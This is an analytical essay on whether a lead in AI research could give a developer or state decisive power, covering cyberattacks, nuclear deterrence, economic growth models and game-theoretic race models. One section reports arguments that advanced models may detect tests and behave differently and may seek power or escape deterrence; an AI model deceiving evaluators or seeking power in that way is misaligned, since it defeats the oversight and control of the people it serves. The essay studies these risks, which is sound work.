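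The top of that range matches the average Chinese lag, but this doesn't prove that chips are the cause. The cheapest model at a given level may have come from a follower that learned from the leader, in which case MIRI's figure already includes some copying. Ho tentatively guesses that the lag has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power has, but a steady leak of methods would also produce a constant lag. Greater secrecy could lengthen the lead a lot if the follower depends on copying, but would do little if the follower is mainly short of chips. The American measures of November 2026 restrict both chips and copying, so if China falls further behind, it will be hard to tell which restriction made the difference.

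## What would turn a research lead into power over others?

A developer nine months ahead of its rivals at first has only better software. To gain power over others, it or its government has to use that software to break into something, build something, earn a great deal more money or win people over. Each of these involves steps that faster AI research does not speed up by itself.

### Decades of weapons in a few years

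Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known military case in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. Guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights were enough for it to win the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

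Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. That holds only for the longer leads. At ten times the usual pace, a three-year lead is worth 30 years of progress and a two-year lead 20, but a one-year lead is worth only ten. Weapons would have to improve about 27 times as fast as usual for a nine-month lead to be worth 20 years, and 80 times as fast for a three-month lead.

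He does think a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves very suddenly, but for a different reason. The first superintelligence might shut down older armed forces by hacking them, or threaten every enemy leader with small drones, before anyone had rebuilt an army.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what better weapons do once an army has them and knows how to use them, but weak evidence of how quickly an army can get them. The coalition was also fighting for a limited aim, against a country with no nuclear weapons. The United States had at least as great a technological advantage when it tried to remake Iraq after 2003, and that attempt is one of the failures on Mateusz's list.

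Getting new weapons into service is slow. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that work on the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. AI could shorten the design work and the paperwork, but workers would still have to build the hull and test it at sea. A country can also be home to the leading AI developers and still be slow to benefit from their lead. The paper describes an American defence establishment with little ability to use the best AI models for much of its important work, because it lacks computing power and buys things slowly.

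### Hacking needs no factories

A model that can break into computers can be used as a weapon as soon as its developer finishes training it. Cyber operations are therefore the fastest route to power, and the one where a lead of a few months matters most. The hard part is breaking into all the important networks at once, with an attack that works on the first try.

In March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast how AI might weaken a rival's control of its nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. The malware has to stay in the network until the attack, which gives the defender time to find it. The defender also probably has several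 networks running different software, and some equipment that isn't digital.

Even an attack that left a government unable to give orders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Hacking would therefore be more useful for delaying a nuclear power's response than for disarming it.

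Countries without nuclear weapons are more exposed. A leader could threaten their banks, power grids and hospitals, and they would have less to threaten in return. But open-weight models are only months behind in cyber skills, so the leader would have to act before its targets could use similar models to find and fix the flaws it planned to exploit.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country that has lost its air force and most of its economy can still destroy its enemy's cities if some of its nuclear weapons survive the first attack. This *second-strike capability* is the main obstacle to military domination. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove it by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with swarms of tiny drones, and shooting down any remaining missiles.

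Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this would be extremely hard, even with very good AI. Missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, where radar is almost useless, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Trucks carrying missiles can hide in tunnels or under netting. The defender can add decoys, jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Most of this is cheap, and a follower can do it without AI as good as the leader's.

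The attacker also has to find nearly everything. Suppose it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and launchers, and the chances are independent. It then has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it needs a 99.99% chance against each one. A single surviving submarine may carry up to 200 warheads.

Some people think an attacker doesn't need a perfect strike. American policy has long included *damage limitation*, the idea that weapons able to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal are worth having because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a president believed this, a good but imperfect AI would make American threats more credible. Most academic specialists disagree, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States.

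The best argument that deterrents are vulnerable is about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that missile defence fails today mainly because stopping a missile costs more than building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and imagines interceptors at $100,000 each.

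But going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, though that might be enough for a leader with a much bigger budget. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious on Pimpale's own figures. At two rocket companies, production makes up 31–51% of spending, and research and administration the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale answers that the bought-in parts would get cheaper too, since much of their price also pays for engineering. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

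The leader would still have to launch radar satellites, tens of thousands of interceptors and a fleet of underwater drones. Rivals could see this and respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that their responses would only delay the leader, because a country without comparable AI could not keep improving its deterrent fast enough. Generous and colleagues worry similarly about the American deterrent, since a submarine designed today has to stay hidden until late in the century.

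So the time it takes to build hardware protects the follower at first but may hurt it later. The follower can put up netting and decoys in weeks, but a better submarine takes a decade. A country that is several years ahead and has very cheap factories might win that contest. A country only a few months ahead probably could not, though Winter-Levy raises one exception. If AI suddenly became much better at finding launchers in data that the leader already collects, rivals would see nothing new in the sky. The leader's president would still have to risk the country on a system that nobody could test in advance.

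### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader that became rich enough might not need to fight. Aschenbrenner thinks that AI and robots could raise growth to tens of percent a year, leaving other economies far behind within a decade. If the leader grew by 30% a year and everyone else by 3%, it would gain a tenfold advantage in ten years. But if the others had the same boom three months later, the leader would never be more than about 7% ahead. Gaining power through wealth therefore depends on keeping rivals out of the boom, or at least well behind in it.

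*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when that might happen. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance without a large outside shock. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can completely replace human workers. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are equal.

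When both blocs have enough hardware and the initial head start is over, the model reduces to two equations:

yearly change in quality gap = λx × (quality gap) + β × (use gap)

yearly change in use gap = ρ × (quality gap) + λz × (use gap)

If λx and λz are negative, each gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies the leader and the leader's market fills up. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. A small lead then grows without limit if

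βρ > λx × λz

If each gap would fade at 20% a year when left alone, the right-hand side is 0.04. The lead then reinforces itself if β and ρ are both above 0.2. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

If hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, uses more AI, learns more from it and earns still more. The shortage can therefore protect the richer bloc, even though it seems to hold both back. The most powerful loop is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI improves AI directly. In the model, this means λx is positive, and the gap then grows whatever the other numbers are, as long as hardware is plentiful.

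Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. Between 39% and 62% of runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. About a fifth were heading back to equality. In the rest, the gap was growing slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which is hard to call decisive.

The 39–62% figure depends heavily on the range assumed for λx and is not a forecast. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Roughly four in five of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only about one in eighteen of the others. With a narrower range for λx, the figure would have been far lower.

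The upper limit of 0.50 is itself shaky. It combines Eth and Davidson's estimate of how much automation would speed up software research with two guesses: that half of software progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying. In their estimate, the leader also gains a fixed amount of extra growth each year, whereas λx is proportional to the existing gap and makes the leader pull away faster the further ahead it is. Sytsma says there is no evidence from which to estimate β and ρ, and tried the full range from 0 to 1 for both.

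The simulations are more useful for comparing a follower's options. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Denial" means slowing the leader's research and restricting its hardware, and "containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Follower's response | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Avoided, without one |
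|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Even strong denial usually came too late if an intelligence explosion was under way. It worked about a quarter of the time when applied earlier. Runs with an explosion typically took ten years to reach the hundredfold gap, though some took three. Runs without one took about fourteen and a half years.

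In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cautions that the model tracks income gaps, not military or geopolitical power. A country can be far richer than another and still be unable to coerce it. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, ten times the gap that Sytsma uses as a benchmark, and still can't make it do what it really doesn't want to do. North Korea has nuclear weapons and cares more about its own survival than anyone else cares about changing it. A hundredfold income gap would give the richer country a great deal of influence over countries that want loans, medicines or computing power. To have such power over a nuclear-armed country, it would have to spend that wealth on something that defeats the nuclear deterrent.

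### Winning people over

A leader could also offer to share its AI. Mateusz quotes a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei for a coalition of democracies that would give more and more countries the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting its strategy. The value of that offer depends on how much better the coalition's AI is than the best alternative. As long as anyone can download a model that is a few months behind, many governments could decline and lose little.

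AI could instead persuade voters directly. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions in about 15% of cases, which they say is more than enough to swing some elections. The experiment took place on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds, so the figure is probably too high for ordinary voters. Opponents would also have persuasive AI, which could offset the leader's unless the leader's was much better.

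A ruler may need a smaller lead to gain power at home than abroad. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robot police and soldiers would no longer have to worry about people refusing orders, which has brought down many rulers. The dictator would need enough robots and reliable control over them, but not a lead over other states. A rival state may have nuclear weapons and AI only a few months behind, while citizens have no deterrent and the ruler may control whatever AI they use.

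### The American monopoly of 1945–49

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb until August 1949, but it did not use the bomb to rule the world. The implications for AI depend on why it didn't.

The United States may have been unable to use its nuclear monopoly to gain power over the Soviet Union, because it had few bombs at first and would have had to fly them past Soviet defences. If that is right, being first with a weapon design gives a country little power until its factories have produced the weapon in quantity, and the same limit would apply to a lead in AI research.

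Another possibility is that America could have turned its nuclear lead into power over others but chose not to. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks that America probably had a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, though he asks for correction from anyone who knows the history better. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports that people at the time seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then threatening a nuclear attack. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a first strike, and they did not want to start another war. This restraint depends on who is ahead, and a government or company with fewer scruples might not show it.

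American leaders may also have thought they had more time. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a 1949 American intelligence report that put the first Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one a few months after the report. A government that expects its monopoly to last another four years has less reason to risk a war. If American leaders had known that theirs would end that summer, more of them might have listened to advocates of a first strike such as John von Neumann.

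These explanations don't exclude one another, and I would not put much weight on a single case.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States enormous influence, but it also set off an arms race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and even.

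### What rivals can do first

If a lead takes years to turn into weapons or wealth, rivals have years to interfere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence on its own. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might threaten Chinese data centres if China were ahead, and that Beijing or Moscow might threaten American ones if the United States were.

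In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the stand-off would be stable. Better AI may also make data centres much harder to hack or infiltrate. Rivals could then only threaten missile strikes, a threat that is far more dangerous to make and harder to believe.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give more reasons to doubt that states would act. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take that risk again if it could clearly see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

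MAIM has a timing problem, because sabotage works best early. In Sytsma's simulations, denial mostly failed once an intelligence explosion had produced a large gap, and Pimpale also expects it to fail once the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI. But early evidence is weak, and few governments would risk a war over it. By the time the evidence is strong enough to persuade them, an attack may no longer work. One attack also might not be enough, because a developer whose research is faster than its rivals' could regain its lead.

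The threat of attack still matters to a leader, because a visible lead is more likely to provoke an attack than an unnoticed one. This threat also makes existing disputes more dangerous. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

### What the developer's own government can do

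A company with a research lead would have to deal with its own government before it could dominate another country's. It has no army, and it depends on local courts, police and power lines. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how a government might use its power over a leading developer.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).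 A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government was thus able to punish a leading developer for setting conditions, but it did not take over the company or stop its research, and Anthropic released a new leading model in November. Shutting out a leading developer also put the Pentagon at a disadvantage, because it had to rely on others. That disadvantage is small while the next-best American company is only weeks behind, but it would be much larger if one company pulled far ahead. A government would then have more reason to seize the company's models than to boycott them, and the company would have more bargaining power.

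### Who would hold the advantage?

All these routes depend on the AI doing what its owner wants, which Sytsma's model assumes explicitly. If that assumption is wrong, a developer could win the race and still have no power, because the AI itself would hold the advantage.

Rendall and colleagues explain how an AI might come to seek power. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and developers can't easily tell which one they have instilled. Tests may not reveal the goal, because advanced models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. More power and resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, including one its developer never intended. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher.

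The steps that turn a lead into power make this worse. A state has to let its AI into military networks to use it for hacking, let it run factories to outproduce rivals, and give it weapons to replace soldiers. A leader in a hurry would have the least time to check whether it could trust the system before taking these steps. Aschenbrenner himself thinks the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its AI safe, which would use up most of a nine-month lead.

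Nuclear deterrence might not work on such an AI either. A government holds back because it has cities to lose, but an AI with copies on computers in many countries might not care about losing any city. Generous and colleagues think that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. Mateusz adds that an AI could be able to overthrow or badly disrupt human civilisation and still not help America or China gain an advantage over the other, because neither could reliably direct it.

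## Does knowing where rivals stand make a race safer?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In their model, the chance of disaster is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. One might instead expect a leader in a hurry to be more careful if it knew exactly how much time it had.

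### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

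A team can make up for low capability by cutting precautions, but it can gain at most 1 that way. μ therefore measures how much capability matters relative to corner-cutting. If μ = 2, the gap between the most and least capable possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

These quantities may be easier to understand in months. In Bostrom's 2017 example, a control method takes six months of extra work. A team that skips it gains six months, so six months counts as 1 and a three-month lead counts as 0.5. The gap is then a lead time, and it stays the same if everyone's research speeds up, provided the safety work still takes six months.

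A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − η, where η is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows any capabilities. They are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it, because it can expect s if it wins and (1 − η)s if its rival does. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when ηs/μ = 1/2, so

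s = μ/(2η), or 1 if that is smaller.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a strong team can afford to be careful. Let s′ be the extra safety that teams choose for each extra unit of capability. A team that cuts its safety by ε then overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself, so its chance of winning rises by ε/(μ(1 − s′)). Its chance of winning anyway was x/μ. Balancing the gain against the cost gives ηs/(1 − s′) = x, and the solution is

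s = x/(1 + η), or 1 if that is smaller.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to below s − gap, so overtaking is worth at most s − gap to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − gap is no more than (1 − η)s. The most careful choice that keeps the leader in front is therefore

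s = gap/η, or 1 if that is smaller.

These match the general formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with the number of teams set to two.

### When public knowledge helps and when it hurts

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 2, η = 1 | μ = 1, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
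| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

The zeros arise because μ/(2η) is 1 in both columns. With private knowledge, the more capable team wins. Its capability is the higher of two random draws, which averages two-thirds of μ, or 1.33 in the left column and 0.67 in the right. Dividing by 1 + η gives average safety levels of 0.67 and 0.44, so the risks are 33% and 56%.

With public knowledge, small gaps are more likely than large ones. Averaging the risk over all gaps gives η/μ − (η/μ)²/3 when μ is at least η. Since η/μ is one half in both columns, the risk in both is 5/12, or 42%.

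Making capabilities public therefore raises the risk in the left column and lowers it in the right. The teams in the right column care less about losing, but their capabilities are also half as large. A team that knows only its own low capability cuts its precautions heavily, even though its rival may be too far behind to make this necessary. When capabilities are public, the team can see that its rival is far behind and keep its precautions.

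When enmity is at its maximum, public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge in this model. At η = 0.5, public knowledge is safer when μ is below about 1.67. Private knowledge is far safer if capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ = 10 and η = 1, the risk is about 1% with private knowledge and 10% with public knowledge. Under private knowledge, a winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which means that both teams have low capability, whereas under public knowledge the teams only have to be close in capability, which happens more often.

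Complete ignorance is hardly an option now, although it looks best in the table. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation, because researchers knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 test their models constantly and know a good deal about their own capability, so the practical choice is between keeping that knowledge private and sharing it.

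### Adding luck

A team with even a tiny advantage always wins this race, which is unrealistic. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology, which could be AI or a biological weapon. If k is a state's performance, x − s, then

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

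The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0, a coin toss decides the winner, and as m grows, the state with the better performance becomes almost certain to win. A state with a performance lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 99% of the time at m = 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer extra effort would bring a country to a bomb. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and a lead had become a much better guide to who would win.

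In their model, telling rivals where they stand may lead them to compete less if they are far apart, but to drop their precautions in order to win if they are close.

Both effects appear even in the model without luck. With μ = 2 and η = 1 again, and capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40% risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival is a full unit behind, it can take every precaution and still win. If the capabilities are instead 1.8 and 1.7, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses 0.9 because it expects to be well ahead. Once it learns how close its rival is, it chooses 0.1, and the risk rises from 10% to 90%.

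Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except when the race is highly decisive. In their simulation with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (m) reaches 6. At that level, a developer with a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. If full precautions take six months, openness would be more dangerous only if a three-month lead, after allowing for time spent on safety, was almost sure to win the race.

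High decisiveness alone doesn't make openness more dangerous, though. With the same μ and η but no luck, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of 49.5% for both public and private knowledge, so the disadvantage of openness in the simulation must shrink again as m becomes very large. At lower enmity, openness can remain safer even without luck, as in the right-hand column of the table.

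### Why decisiveness matters so much to level rivals

Consider two states that know they are exactly level. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth ηs more than losing, and the cut costs ε/2 as before. The gain and the cost balance at

s = 2/(mη), or 1 if that is smaller.

When m = 1, even a state with maximum enmity takes every precaution, because cutting corners buys so little. At m = 10, the same state's safety falls to 0.2. Working out both states' best choices for larger gaps, still with η = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

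| Decisiveness | Rivals level | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| m = 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| m = 5 | 60% | 47% | 17% |
| m = 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Learning that they are level does no harm when m = 2, but it is the worst thing rivals could learn when m is 5 or more. The 8% in the second row comes entirely from the follower. With a gap of 0.5, the leader takes every precaution, but the follower cuts its safety to 0.78 and wins 36% of the time. Without luck, a reckless follower would be harmless because it would always lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that people who fall behind in a laboratory race choose the unsafe option more often.

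A belief that a research lead is decisive can enter this model in two ways. A developer that expects a lead of a few months to settle who reaches superintelligence first believes that m is high. If it also expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would lose a lot if a rival won, so η is high even if it has no hostility toward that rival. Each belief makes level rivals less careful, because they choose a safety level of 2/(mη). They take every precaution when m = 3 and η = 0.5, but a fifth of them when m = 10 and η = 1.

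The more decisive people believe a research lead to be, the weaker the case that openness calms the race. Their belief matters, rather than the true m, because developers choose their precautions before anyone knows m. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger. They gave large language models as an example because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now, but an exaggerated belief in decisiveness would still increase the danger in the way they describe.

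The developers' positions in late 2026 make this a practical worry. If full precautions took six months, the four weeks or so between Anthropic and OpenAI would be a gap of about 0.15, and China's average lag of seven months would be a gap of more than 1. In a race without luck, a leader with enmity η = 1 would then take only 15% of the precautions because of its American rival, however far behind China was. Reassuring news about China would not change this unless the two American companies minded losing to each other much less. With a four-week lead, the leader would take full precautions only if its enmity towards its closest rival were 0.15 or lower.

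### More teams, and more ways to fail

With five teams instead of two, the risks for μ = 2 and η = 1 become 60% if nobody knows anything, 67% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. Adding three competitors raises the risk more than any change in what they know, and removes most of the benefit of ignorance. Under private knowledge, though, more teams can slightly lower the risk. With μ = 4 and η = 0.5, it falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

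Market structure can also affect how much developers invest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the AI sooner, but it can make that AI more or less likely to be catastrophic, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry's resources among more firms in the same model also shifts those resources towards speed. Developers might therefore reduce the risk more by merging projects than by telling each other where they stand.

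The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is doubtful for AI, since every leading developer trains and uses powerful models during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. When each counts for half, a state gives up just as much to be cautious but has only half as much influence on the outcome. Ignorance is then far less protective. In a race without luck and with no information, the risk rises from 0% to 50% for μ = 2 and η = 1, and from 0% to 25% for μ = 1 and η = 0.5.

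Competitors may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. In another extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a careful state takes fewer precautions against a careless rival than against another careful one. News that a rival is careless could therefore do harm even if it revealed nothing about the rival's capability.

### Bad information and fixed capability

Both models also assume that public knowledge is accurate, but developers don't have accurate knowledge of where their rivals stand. For example, open AI models appear to lag much further behind on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones. Suppose that full precautions take six months, η = 1 and there is no luck. A leader that believes its closest rival is four months behind takes two-thirds of the precautions. If it knew that the true gap was eight months, it could take all of them. Better measurements would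 make this leader safer, but would make a leader that had overestimated its lead less safe.

Developers can also choose what to reveal, and they can bluff or spy. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model leaves out these choices, as well as decisions to spend more or stay out of the race. A follower in the model that learns it is behind can respond only by cutting its precautions, but a real one can also raise money and buy chips. So even when the model predicts that openness will make developers more careful, the same news could make real developers go faster.

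The most questionable assumption may be that every precaution reduces speed, and always at the same rate. Some safety work makes a model more useful, since customers want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. A developer would do that work whatever it knew about its rivals, so only the precautions that slow it down would depend on the gap between them. In an August 2023 draft of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Trager and others in which the trade-off between safety and performance could vary. States chose more safety when the trade-off was more concave, so that the first precautions reduced performance relatively little. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a risk-averse state will invest less in safety research if it is unsure whether the research will work.

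### Waiting for a safer technology

Developers make safety choices repeatedly, and they can delay using a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states whose knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so a follower can catch up or overtake. In each period, a state can wait, use the most capable version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

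A close race can be safer than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower gambles on a risky version because it can't win otherwise. Once it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the shared risk falls. If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, it holds back while behind, and catching up raises the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up and those level at the front have little reason to cheat, but a runner who is a little behind may be able to win only by taking a short cut.

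This complicates the advice to reassure a leader by showing it that it is ahead, since the follower gets the same news. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) shows that competitors who learn they are far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Whether a follower gives up or gambles depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing. A follower that expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage has more reason to gamble.

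Stafford and colleagues also raise a problem for Bostrom's favourable view of openness about safety techniques. Making a technology safer directly reduces accidents, but it may also encourage a state to use a more dangerous version than it would have dared to before. In their model, safety improvements can increase the total risk until the technology passes a certain level of safety, after which further improvements always help. Improvements start to help sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals were already willing to take large risks.

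### News that a rival has stopped

In a race that lasts for years, a developer can respond to what its rival does, so it might slow down if it could see that its rival had slowed down too. The one-shot models leave out this use of information.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Disaster can strike while either firm is still advancing. If both stop before a disaster, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built. The risk may eventually grow so large that a firm would rather stop even if its rival's technology stood still. When each firm immediately sees whether the other has stopped, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

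The outcome is less certain if the news takes time. In one of their examples, each firm discounts the future by 10% a year, its own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year, and the disaster rate is 1 a year. These are continuous rates, and I have read the model's unit of time as a year. Racing forever can be an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other firm. With faster news, every equilibrium eventually ends in a stop. On these numbers, two firms that trust each other to act rationally could tolerate a lot of secrecy.

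Doubt about the rival changes this. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and a 92% chance that it will never stop whatever happens. The effect of faster news then reverses twice:

| Average time before news of a stop arrives | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Stop together, or race forever |
| Between about 7 and 28 months | Only race forever |
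| Less than about 7 months | Stop, possibly one after the other |

Two rational firms can agree to stop on the same date, but each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news of a rival's stopping arrives slowly, waiting for proof means years of extra danger, so the firms may keep to the date. When news arrives somewhat faster, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. When news arrives very quickly, a firm can stop first without losing much, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow.

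Even with instant news, Fudenberg and Koh can prove only that two rational firms in this example race forever at most 30% of the time. The example also uses an extremely high disaster rate, a 63% chance of catastrophe in a single year of racing, so the 7 and 28 months are not forecasts for AI. They do show that a modest improvement in transparency could make things worse even if complete transparency would make them better.

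### Pacing and hidden models

A real pause need not be permanent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is not a risk until the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. *Pacing* means keeping level with safety research.

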